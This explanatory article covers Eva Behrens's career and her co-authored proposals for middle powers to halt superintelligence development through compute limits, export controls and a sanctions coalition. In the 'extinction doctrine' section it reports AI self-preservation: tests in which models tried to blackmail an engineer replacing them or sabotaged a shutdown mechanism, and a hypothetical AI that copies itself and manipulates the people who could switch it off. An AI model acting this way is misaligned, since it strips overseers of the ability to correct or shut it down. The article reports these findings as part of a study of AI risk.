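# Eva Behrens on compute limits and halting the development of superintelligence

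## Who is Eva Behrens, and what has she published?

Eva Behrens is a European AI policy researcher who studies the international governance of the most powerful AI systems. She has co-written a series of papers on how states could stop the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across all strategically important tasks. Her co-authors are Alex Amadori; Gabriel Alfour, a founder of the AI company Conjecture; and Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI. She has also worked at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, on the more conventional question of which parts of AI policy need international rules.

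All of Eva Behrens's known work on stopping ASI is joint, and the papers do not attribute individual arguments to any of the four co-authors. No proposal for a legal limit on computing power, or for a change to the EU's AI Act, has turned up under her name alone. Her views on both are therefore known only from positions she shares with others.

### From trade policy to AI

The Centre for Future Generations' profile *Eva Behrens* lists degrees in mechanical engineering and China studies, and a Master of Public Administration from University College London (UCL), where she also researched national innovation systems, the firms, universities and public bodies that produce a country's new technology. The Org's *Eva Behrens*, an entry in a commercial staff directory, adds Humboldt University in Berlin and Peking University. The directory is not a reliable source for dates, though, because it lists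 her as "currently" at the start-up programme Entrepreneur First since January 2023 but lists a job that began five months later as past experience.

Her early jobs had little to do with AI. She worked on emerging technology and trade at the Federation of German Industries, the umbrella body of the country's industrial associations. The Center for Data Innovation's profile, *Eva Behrens*, describes the same job as industrial policy and economic relations between China and Europe. For the OECD, which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, she did strategic foresight on fiscal policy, which means testing a policy against several possible futures. The Org also mentions a project on Finland's green transition. Her work on China is relevant to her later papers on superintelligence, which center on rivalry between superpowers.

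She then became a policy fellow at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data and AI, where she focused on European AI policy. Her work from that time includes *5 Q's for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI*, an interview about algorithm auditing with the co-founder of a London company that checks other firms' algorithms. The EU was still working on its AI Act at the time.

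Kazim described an audit with a technical and a non-technical part. For the technical part, the company tests for bias across demographic groups, explainability (whether anyone can find out why the system gave a result), robustness and privacy. For the non-technical part, it reviews documentation, internal reporting and whether the client has its systems under control. The tests depend on how the system is used, so a hiring tool needs a bias check but a trading algorithm does not. Behrens asked how this differs from financial auditing, and what private auditors would do once governments began to enforce AI laws. Kazim thought it was some years too early to tell, but expected the AI Act to become the de facto global standard, as the EU's data protection law had for privacy.

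Those are Kazim's opinions, and we can learn only so much about Behrens's own views from the questions she asks. Still, the interview's subject is very different from that of her later work. The harms they discuss come from ordinary systems already in use, such as a recruitment tool that was biased against women, and neither of them mentions superintelligence or the computing power behind large models.

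### Which AI problems need international rules?

She moved to international policy on advanced AI at the Centre for Future Generations, where she started in June 2023, according to The Org. The centre's profile lists her as an Advanced AI Researcher working on policy, with interests including hardware and risk management. The profile is undated, so it does not show whether she still works there.

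Her main signed work from this period was *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published on 13 November 2024. The report starts from the observation that international cooperation is slow and expensive, so states should save it for the problems that need it. Behrens is the fifth of 17 authors, and the report brought her employer together with institutions including Oxford's Martin School, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a Stanford laboratory.

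The method is a sorting exercise. The authors take nine policy areas and judge each by four factors that give states a reason to act together:

- cross-border externalities, where harm from a system built in one country lands in another;
- regulatory arbitrage, where companies move to wherever the rules are loosest;
- uneven governance capacity, where some states lack the means to govern AI by themselves;
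- interoperability, where rules and technical standards have to fit together across borders.

Dennis and colleagues find a strong case for international rules in five areas: oversight of compute providers (the companies that rent out large clusters of AI chips), content provenance (establishing where a text or image came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. They find lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary of the report, concludes that states should handle these last four areas nationally, or at least with less international involvement.

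The place of chip distribution in that ranking is slightly at odds with her later work, because the agreement she co-wrote relies heavily on export controls for AI hardware. The two texts do not flatly contradict each other, since the 2024 report is about where states already have an incentive to cooperate and the agreement is a plan for pressuring states that refuse. But the later position is not a simple extension of the earlier one, because nothing in the 2024 findings amounts to a call to stop AI development.

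The report's findings are for policymakers in general, with no specific request to the EU. The Centre for Future Generations published such requests in other texts. *Advanced AI*, a 2024 report by Daan Juijn, asks the European Commission to add a stricter tier to the AI Act for the next generations of general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act*, an unsigned commentary from the same year, calls for compulsory outside evaluations before companies develop or release such models. Behrens was Juijn's colleague, but her name is on neither text.

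### The papers on superintelligence

The first of her papers with Amadori, Alfour and Miotti, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), appeared in September 2025. It sorts experts' views on how advanced AI will affect the world into three camps. A follow-up, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, examines what superpowers and weaker states would do if nobody coordinated to prevent dangerous AI development. A third paper builds on that one and proposes an agreement through which middle powers (states with significant influence but no chance of winning a race to ASI) could try to prevent anyone from building it.

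Within about a year, her published work went from ranking areas for cooperation to designing a coalition against a technology. She doesn't explain the shift in personal terms in any of these texts, and the only visible clue is her change of co-authors.

### Conjecture and ControlAI

Conjecture is a London technology company that works on AI safety. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in 2022. ControlAI is a non-profit campaign group whose founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, previously worked on AI policy at Conjecture. The two organisations are separate, but they share people and a conviction that superintelligence could end in disaster.

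ControlAI's *About Us* describes an organisation that seeks press coverage, makes videos, lobbies politicians and drafts legislation, including bills for the United Kingdom and the United States. Its central claim is that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than humans, so successfully building superintelligence would put humanity at risk of extinction. In Britain it is a company limited by guarantee, a common form for non-profits. In the United States it has 501(c)(4) status, a tax category that gives non-profits wide freedom to lobby.

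ControlAI's American arm is also listed in the Bundestag's lobby register (2026). Its entry shows a single large donor for February to December 2025, Secure Future Research, which gave between 110,001 and 120,000 euros for general purposes. The entry reports no spending on lobbying in that period.

Behrens's own tie to these organisations is less clear. The title page of the doctrines paper lists four names without affiliations. She is not among the nine people in the team list on ControlAI's page, but the list is undated and may be older than her papers with Miotti. The Bundestag's lobby register, in an entry last changed on 11 November 2026, names only Miotti as lobbying directly, but Behrens could work for ControlAI as a researcher without being named there. One wiki record lists her as ControlAI's Special Projects Lead in 2026, but the record's own check could not verify the title.

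Behrens has co-written with a founder of Conjecture and with the founder of ControlAI. Her employment at either organisation is unconfirmed, so there is no basis for attributing to her what they publish without her name.

### Training, compute, and three ways to limit it

Readers need a few technical terms to follow the papers. Training is the process that creates an AI model. Programmers write a learning algorithm, which adjusts the model bit by bit in response to large amounts of data. Because nobody writes the model's abilities by hand, even its developers have trouble predicting its behaviour.

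Compute is the computation used to train or run a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one multiplication or addition on a chip. In Juijn's example, multiplying two pairs of numbers and adding the results takes three FLOP. Training runs for leading models use far more. The most important figure in European law is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so a single H100 would need about 160 years to perform 10^25. Ten thousand of them would need about six days at peak speed, but longer in practice because chips do not sustain that speed throughout a training run.

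This arithmetic explains why policymakers took an interest in compute. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset unnoticed, but a large training run takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Outsiders can detect and count these chips, which come from a highly concentrated supply chain. As of 2024, Juijn estimated that training compute was growing by a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate the largest runs grow tenfold in about 19 months, which is a problem for any law that sets a fixed compute threshold.

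Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so today's frontier models will be ordinary later. Some writers define it more narrowly. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), for example, reserves the term for highly capable models that could have sufficiently dangerous abilities. Amadori and colleagues distinguish artificial superintelligence (ASI) from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could automate most tasks that humans perform. ASI would surpass the brightest human minds in every domain or, on some definitions, the combined intelligence of humanity.

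Proposals for limiting AI development often mention the same quantities of compute but would require very different things. A compute threshold triggers duties. The Centre for Future Generations explains that under the AI Act, regulators presume a general-purpose model belongs in the higher-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then run extra stress tests, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements, but may still train the model and follow it with one ten times as large. An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a similar threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

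A compute cap bans training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. If the EU turned its 10^25 figure into a cap, a larger training run would be illegal however carefully the company tested the result. One weakness of a fixed cap is that it permits more capable models every year, because better algorithms get the same ability from less compute.

A pause stops some kind of development for a set period or until a condition holds. A cap on FLOP is one obvious way to enforce a pause, but a government could instead forbid certain research outright. A pause with no end date becomes a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of this open-ended kind from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of ASI. The agreement would stop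 dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk, while people keep access to current, safe applications. The middle-power agreement that Behrens co-wrote would work alongside rules like these. It would put pressure on states to join, and leave most of the detail of inspection to a separate verification framework, the rules by which states check that nobody is developing prohibited AI.

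## Why do Behrens and her co-authors want development halted?

Behrens and her co-authors want development halted because they don't think anyone can safely win a race to superintelligence. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, they expect whichever country is slightly ahead to extend its lead until it can overpower everyone else. Rivals who see this coming might go to war to stop it, and the leader might lose control of its own systems. Their first paper covers which experts believe which parts of this scenario, and their second covers what states would do if it were true.

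### Three doctrines about the future of AI

For the doctrines paper, Amadori and colleagues collected public statements by AI researchers, company heads and commentators, mostly from primary sources such as essays, interviews and social media posts. They don't explain how they chose whom to quote, and they don't count how many experts hold each view, so the paper is good evidence that prominent people hold these positions but not of how common each one is.

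The four later presented the paper at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. In the proceedings, Behrens and Alfour give their affiliation as Conjecture, and Amadori and Miotti give theirs as ControlAI.

Proponents of the dominance doctrine predict that the first actor to build ASI will gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead large enough to overpower all others at little cost to itself. They expect AI to speed up AI research until nobody can catch the leader, then to produce weapons that armed forces with older technology cannot match. Examples include missile defences that make nuclear retaliation unreliable and cyberattacks that disable it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the doctrine's clearest representative. Proponents assume that whoever builds ASI will be able to control it.

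Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect the same speed and power, but predict that humanity will lose control of the AI. Nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make such a system pursue its operators' goals, and people like the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky do not expect a solution in time. The AI might copy itself onto other hardware, manipulate the people who could switch it off, or become so embedded in infrastructure and armies that nobody dares to switch it off. Almost any goal it then pursued would require energy and materials, and eventually it would take those that people need to live.

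Amadori and colleagues' most concrete evidence for this comes from tests in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. The situations were artificial, and the authors acknowledge that the models were too weak to succeed. The tests show that such behaviour occurs, but not whether better methods would remove it.

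People who hold the replacement doctrine are a looser group. They expect AI to take over many human tasks while leaving sovereign states and a recognisable economy in place. The paper's standard example is Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Some expect there to be more jobs, and others expect almost none. Their worries include inequality, mass manipulation and decisions for which no human is accountable.

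The camps disagree about whether ASI is coming soon and whether its makers could control it. Not everyone fits neatly into one camp. Amadori and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under all three headings, for his hope that democracies can turn an AI lead into a lasting advantage, his estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe, and his essay in which AI cures most diseases without upending the world order.

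The probabilities in the paper also need care because the experts were not all answering the same question. Behrens and her co-authors reproduce a Wikipedia list of the chances that experts give to extinction through loss of control, which vary enormously, from zero for LeCun to above 95% for Yudkowsky. The list gives 50% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but that figure comes from an interview answer about whether humanity could find a good way forward. Elsewhere in the paper, his estimate is 10 to 20% over three decades. Amodei's range covers misuse and war as well as loss of control.

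A bigger problem is that the replacement doctrine changes between versions. In the paper, its adherents include Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who both expect very fast progress. In *Three main views on the future of AI*, the authors' online summary, it is only the belief that progress will soon plateau. That belief is hard to defend after the advances of 2026. But someone could expect AI to do nearly all human work and still doubt that it would let one state conquer the rest, and rapid progress alone does not refute that position. A reader of the summary pointed out that it also omits people who think ASI could have non-human values benign enough for us to live with.

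### How a small lead could grow

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* focuses on a world in which AI systems have automated the key parts of AI research (automated AI R&D). Until then, human talent and working hours limit how fast anyone can progress. Afterwards, the quality of an actor's best AI determines how quickly it gets a better one, so the leader improves fastest and its advantage "can only grow". Its four authors think this makes the future easier to forecast than usual, because a single factor decides almost everything.

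A small example, which is not the authors' own model, shows how much depends on the details. Suppose a leader starts with an AI capability of 120 and a follower with 100, and both improve in rounds. In the first version, research speed depends on present capability, so a system at 100 improves by 20% in a round, one at 120 by 24%, and one at 200 by 40%. Each round, capability C becomes C × (1 + C/500).

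| Rule for each round | Leader after five rounds | Follower after five rounds | Leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate rises with capability | 749 | 411 | 82% |
| Both grow by 20% | 299 | 249 | 20% |
| Diminishing returns: both gain 20 points | 220 | 200 | 10% |
| First rule, but leaks let the follower close half the gap after each round | 749 | 735 | 2% |

In the first row, which follows the authors' account, the leader begins 20% ahead and ends 82% ahead, but its lead in time doesn't grow. The follower reaches the leader's starting level of 120 after one round, and stays exactly one round behind as long as both have equal resources. The capability gap widens because one round comes to represent a larger gain in capability. The argument therefore depends on whether the leader could do something decisive before the follower reaches the same level. Aschenbrenner thinks it could, and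 wrote that a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

In the other rows the lead stops growing or shrinks. If ideas become harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them, each round adds the same 20 points and the follower slowly catches up in relative terms. Leaks have an even stronger effect, because the follower benefits from the leader's explosive growth without having to produce it.

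Sytsma (2026) gives a much fuller model of the same question in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, from the American research institute RAND. The model tracks two competing economies. The gap in their technology, Δx, changes at the rate φ + λΔx + βΔz, where φ is a constant and Δz is the gap in how widely they use AI. If λ is positive, the technology gap reinforces itself, and if λ is negative, imitation narrows it. The β term represents what developers learn from the wide use of their systems.

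Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations of such parameters. Early leads faded in some runs, but in others even modest leads compounded into extreme dominance. "Can only grow" is therefore too strong as a general claim about AI leads. The results still give the authors' critics little support, because Sytsma also found that a lead can compound without any self-improving AI, when the leader reinvests its profits in hardware. The follower's countermeasures work far better early on and generally do little once self-improvement drives the gap. Sytsma's model measures income, not military power, and assumes that AI can replace all human labour and stays under control.

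So far, AI capabilities have spread quickly. In *The Great AI Game* (2026), Johannes Späth of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs describes a "rubber band" pattern in which openly available models close the gap to the frontier within months. Späth adds that this may not last, since companies are trying harder to protect their best models from imitators. The pattern is also limited evidence about the later period that worries Behrens and her co-authors, because people still do some of the research at the leading companies, although AI does a growing share. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* supports their claim that if AI can rapidly improve itself, countries that are behind will never catch up.

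### Dominance, war or loss of control

If a lead compounds, the United States and China have a strong reason to race, because coming second could mean permanent subordination. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that governments will back these efforts with money and security on a scale that companies could not manage alone. It describes three ways the race could end, unless states coordinate to prevent it, if AI capable of giving a DSA is feasible.

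One superpower might win the race and keep control of its AI. It could then shut down every other AI programme by threat or force, and nobody could challenge it again. Even its own citizens might not benefit, since the few people controlling the ASI would no longer need to fear courts, voters or the army. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the same point against those who want the United States to race on behalf of democracy.

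The second ending is war. If progress is predictable or the leader's programme is visible, its rivals will at some point realise that they are going to lose and have one last chance to act. They might attack data centres or chip factories. Katzke and Futerman think the leader can't easily avoid this, because protecting its research from spies gives rivals more reason to use force, while letting them steal it helps them keep pace and leaves the leader with little to gain from the race.

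In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy sets out the case that China would probably notice a US acceleration toward ASI in time if it took months or years. A sudden breakthrough could take China by surprise, while very slow progress might not give the United States a decisive advantage. The institute also lists a reason to doubt the whole scenario, which is that even ASI would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly argues that an attacker would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a bearable level, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

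I find this objection strong against the first ending, but much weaker against the second.

A government that believes its rival is about to gain a DSA has the same motive to strike whether or not it is right. But not everyone accepts that racing makes war more likely. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

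In the third ending, the AI escapes human control, and humanity goes extinct or is permanently disempowered. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they point out that the assumptions behind the case for racing make it more likely. An AI can give its owner a decisive advantage only if it improves extremely fast, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. Competition also draws money and people away from that work.

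The list of endings omits the possibility that leads stay small, in which case several countries could develop very powerful AI at about the same time and deter one another, as nuclear powers do. The only alternative in the authors' summary is a plateau, in which AI never becomes that powerful. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, they say they don't expect a nuclear-style balance because automated AI R&D lets the winner take everything. This answer again relies on the claim that leads compound, so it is only as strong as that claim.

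### Do states have to race?

The prediction also depends on governments seeing the contest as Amadori and colleagues do. They themselves quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who called the US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction, useful to American companies that want money and light regulation. By June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw it as real. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. But AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes continuing disagreement inside both superpowers about what winning would mean. A government that wants better products and a stronger economy has less reason to risk war than one that is trying to get to ASI first.

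Even governments that accept the whole argument might still avoid a race. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other holds back too. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman's example payoffs, read in the order that fits their explanation, are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

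With these numbers, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from restraint and 1 + p from racing, so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine. But the payoffs are invented, and the most important is the 2 for winning alone. A government that is confident of controlling ASI might value that outcome at 12, in which case racing is always better and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Whether the superpowers face a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on the same assumption that separates the dominance doctrine from the extinction doctrine, which is whether ASI can be controlled.

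Trust can fail even when everyone understands the danger. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will go ahead. They propose inspections so that each side can check that the other is holding back. RAND reaches a compatible result in a separate model of the race, where incentives favour acceleration until states create ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

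All of this is consistent with the view of Behrens and her co-authors, who predict a race only if coordination fails. But Katzke and Futerman want the superpowers to reach an understanding, while Behrens and her co-authors designed an agreement that middle powers could start without the superpowers.

### The Vassal's Wager

Middle powers have few good options in this race. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold essential parts of the AI supply chain, but the authors expect the superpowers to replace these within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but rivals might not believe the threat. It is hard to say exactly which step in AI research would trigger a strike, and such a threat can't be carried out gradually.

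That leaves what the authors call the Vassal's Wager, in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes it wins. For this to work, the superpower has to build ASI first, avoid a major war, keep control of the AI, and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forces it to. If each step had a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the wager would pay off only 24% of the time. The 70% is arbitrary, but it shows that the wager can be a bad bet even if each step is likely to succeed.

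Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers support the United States but keep some leverage, for example by building the factories, robots and chips that powerful AI needs. It also proposes "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington cut off their access to AI. This responds to the claim that vassals would have no recourse, but the United States would have to accept the switches, and they would have to keep working against an opponent with ASI.

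Chatham House presents the United Arab Emirates' alignment with the United States as a choice made from strength, since the country gave up full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and huge investments. That may be a good deal with today's AI, but it is unclear whether the United States would keep its side once it no longer needed the Emirates. Access is already uncertain. SDA Bocconi Insight's *AI geopolitics* recounts that the US government temporarily blocked Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, which showed businesses that depend on American models that Washington can take them away.

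### What if progress slows down?

The authors are less confident about a world in which AI stops improving before it can automate AI R&D or decide a war between superpowers. No single factor would determine the outcome, so they list risks instead of making a detailed forecast. Weaker AI could still produce weapons that upset nuclear deterrence. Automation could cause mass unemployment and concentrate power among very few people. Persuasive systems could flood the public with manipulative messages tailored to each person.

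They expect the manipulation to harm democracies most, because democracies depend on open debate. They also expect middle powers to lose bargaining power if American or Chinese companies come to run large parts of their economies, even if nobody has built ASI.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges that, after AI reaches human level, superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt. That would allow more time to test methods of control and to negotiate, but also more time for a rival to notice that it was losing.

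Someone who holds the replacement doctrine could reply that a halt would sacrifice medical and economic progress to prevent something that was never going to happen. Amadori and colleagues answer that governments cannot wait for experts to agree, because by then relations between the superpowers may be too poor, or AI too far along, for any agreement to work. They add that unemployment and mass manipulation deserve international attention in any case. Those are good reasons to regulate AI, but governments could tackle both problems without halting ASI development. The case for a halt depends on a real chance of dominance, war or extinction, though not on certainty, since none of those outcomes would leave much opportunity to try again.

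## How would middle powers halt development without the superpowers' consent?

Middle powers would sign a binding agreement and, once enough of them had joined, restrict AI trade with every state outside it. Penalties would grow as an outsider's AI research became more dangerous, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force. Behrens and her co-authors hope this pressure would eventually lead the United States and China to prefer joining to racing. Critics doubt that middle powers would sign such an agreement or stay united once the United States pushed back.

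The plan comes from *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*. An account named eva b posted the paper's summary on the discussion forum LessWrong, using "we" throughout.

### A halt with no end date

The agreement is meant to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from developing ASI. It would set red lines for AI research and leave the detailed rules to a verification framework, such as articles IV to IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues, which allows today's safe applications.

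The halt in that draft could last decades, because its end depends on safety rather than a fixed date. Amadori wrote in a personal comment that a ban would give humanity "extra decades to figure out what to do" but would not solve the problem indefinitely.

A pause of fixed length works differently. In 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. During a six-month pause, a company can keep buying chips and planning its next model, then start training on the day the pause ends. A conditional halt has no fixed end date, but somebody has to judge when the condition has been met. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes one possible condition from an October 2025 statement by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. It would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers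 can build it safely and controllably. Experts disagree so much about AI that requiring scientific consensus could block superintelligence for a very long time.

Others want to slow development without stopping it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. It would start with a deal between the major powers, including the United States and China, whereas Behrens and her co-authors want a plan that can start without either country.

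### From export controls to isolation

Members would first restrict trade. Comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software would deprive foreign AI programmes of equipment, and restrictions on importing AI services from non-members would deprive them of customers.

The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents. Under the chemical weapons treaty, members may not sell certain chemicals to countries outside it, so a country that wants normal trade has a reason to join. The AI agreement would create the same incentive by restricting trade in products that matter far more to the world economy.

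SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, warns that export controls aimed at particular states or at purely strategic goals can undermine the legitimacy of the whole system. The agreement partly avoids this problem because its rules would apply to every non-member, and any state could escape them by joining. The United States and China would still see themselves as the targets, since they lead AI development.

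It is less clear how much the controls would achieve. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. A coalition that included the Netherlands would have a stronger position, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the authors predict in their earlier paper that superpowers could replace such suppliers within a few years, so the controls might only delay development.

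If an outsider went on to more dangerous research, the penalties would escalate. Members would strengthen their export controls, then add targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut the offender off from their economies altogether. The agreement would specify in advance which countermeasure follows each breach.

Members would take each step at the same time, so that the United States couldn't aim its whole response at one country, as it could if the Netherlands alone stopped selling chip-making machines to American firms. If thirty countries acted on the same day under the same rule, the United States would have to spread its retaliation across all of them, which would do more harm to itself. With fixed rules, a government also knows exactly what will happen if it crosses a line, and a nervous member has a harder time arguing for waiting.

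### Who would have to sign?

The authors recommend that the agreement take effect once its signatories represent at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a country can show it is willing to take part without antagonising a superpower or taking on the burdens of a coalition too small to have any influence.

The table applies this rule to rounded figures for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates.

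| Signatory | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18.0% | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Japan | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Canada | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Total for these four | 27.0% | 8.3% |
| India | 3.5% | 17.8% |
| Total with India | 30.5% | 26.1% |

The EU, the UK, Japan and Canada would easily meet the GDP requirement, but not the population requirement. They have about 680 million people and would need roughly 1.65 billion. India could close the gap by itself. Without India, they would need a group such as Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines, which together would bring them just above 20% of the world's population.

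The EU and India alone would meet both the GDP and population requirements, with about 21.5% of world GDP and 23% of world population. The EU is nearly indispensable, because the other four in the table together have only 12.5% of world GDP. This gives individual European governments a lot of power over the plan, since EU sanctions normally require unanimity.

If the agreement adjusted GDP for price differences between countries, the EU, the UK, Japan and Canada would have only slightly more than 20%, so losing any one of them could take the group below the threshold.

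The Paris climate agreement had a similar double rule. To take effect, it needed 55 countries that produced 55% of global emissions. Fortune (2016) reported that 60 countries had ratified it by September 2016, but they accounted for only about 47.5% of emissions. The emissions threshold made it hard for the agreement to start without the biggest polluters. The AI rule has no such requirement, so it could take effect without any country that builds frontier AI. The drawback is that a coalition could meet both thresholds and still lack Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced chips.

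A coalition of this size would still have influence. Taipei Times (2026) published an argument that a united alliance of middle powers could rival the influence of the United States and China because its members have complementary strengths, such as Canada's energy and Britain's financial sector. But that influence depends on unity, which the activation rule can't guarantee.

### Why would a superpower join?

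The authors expect the coalition to keep growing, because each new member increases the disadvantages of staying outside. They think that at some point each superpower could badly weaken its rival by joining.

The shares of GDP show how this might work. The five signatories in the table represent about 30% of the world economy, the United States 26% and China 17%. The bloc would have 47% of world GDP if China joined, or 57% if the United States joined instead. Whichever superpower stayed outside would lose most of its foreign markets and suppliers, and would have a strong reason to follow.

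But the superpower that joins first has to stop its own ASI programme while its rival's is still running, and it will do so only if it trusts the coalition to stop the rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to question whether a pause must go against a country's self-interest, but it also reports a counterargument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. Shortly after the October 2025 statement, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than 53 billion dollars. An American government that expects China to carry on regardless has little reason to stop first.

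Behrens and her co-authors warn that this depends on timing. If countries adopt the agreement early, diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough. Once a superpower believes ASI is within reach, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and even complete isolation may not deter it.

A commenter on the proposal made the same point, suggesting that leaders who expect ASI in two to five years would bear huge economic costs to get it. Amadori found this reasonable and said it was why the proposal included the more extreme measures. Amadori also expected that some of the penalties would have to be used, and hoped that in "darker timelines" economic isolation would slow the superpowers long enough for middle powers to prepare military deterrence.

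The middle powers' plan is much less peaceful than its trade restrictions make it seem. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so there may be little time in which economic pressure could be enough.

### Would the coalition hold?

The most detailed public criticism is by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He calls the paper "admirably honest" about what it would take for middle powers to stop ASI, and considers its measures the only ones that could achieve what the superintelligence statement asks for. He sees this as a problem because, he argues, the strategy has no off-ramps, greatly rewards any member that defects, and requires countries with very different political systems to threaten a country that many of them regard as an ally. He sees no way that the US government would let other countries dictate its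 AI policy.

Leicht also thinks promoting the plan would do harm even if nobody adopted it. Middle-power governments are short of money and worried about their standing, so they would distrust advisers who ask them to sacrifice national interests for a global mission. Americans would see the plan as an attempt to regulate US companies without consulting US voters. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats his view as one of the main strands in the literature on middle powers and AI.

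No reply to Leicht from Behrens or her co-authors has turned up, but Amadori answered a similar objection about defection. A commenter had pointed out that Washington could pressure members one at a time, even if they had promised to share the burden. Amadori called this a good point that there had not been time to address in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. Amadori thought the agreement would ultimately need "deep buy in" from middle powers on the dangers of ASI, including the danger that one superpower ends up ruling everyone.

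A government that joined mainly for commercial reasons, rather than because it believed ASI was dangerous, would be easy to buy off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one member's departure raises the chance that somebody builds ASI by one percentage point. If its government thinks ASI would cost the country the equivalent of 50 years of national income, leaving has an expected cost of half a year's income, and few American offers could match that. If it expects to lose only one year's income, the expected cost is 1% of a year's income, which a good trade deal might cover.

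Recent experience supports the sceptics. Nagy's *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure* examines how Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada failed to resist American tariff threats together. He describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each country could resist with the others or make its own deal. The countries had no binding agreement with automatic penalties, which Behrens and her co-authors propose to add. But they also faced only tariffs, a much smaller threat than the retaliation an embargo on American AI would provoke.

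Middle powers have also had trouble attracting support for a far milder initiative, a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started on the responsible use of military AI. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, both superpowers endorsed the 2023 outcome document, only the United States endorsed the next, and neither endorsed the 2026 document, which fewer states signed overall.

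Amadori mentions that over 70 British politicians have called on their prime minister to lead an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence. This suggests some political interest, but it is a much smaller step than a government agreeing to embargo the United States.

The agreement would hurt its members even without retaliation. Chip and equipment makers would lose some of their biggest customers, and businesses could lose access to the best AI services. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) predicts that the next big advance in AI cyber capabilities will come from the United States or China, so a coalition that restricted AI services from those countries could also find it harder to defend its own networks.

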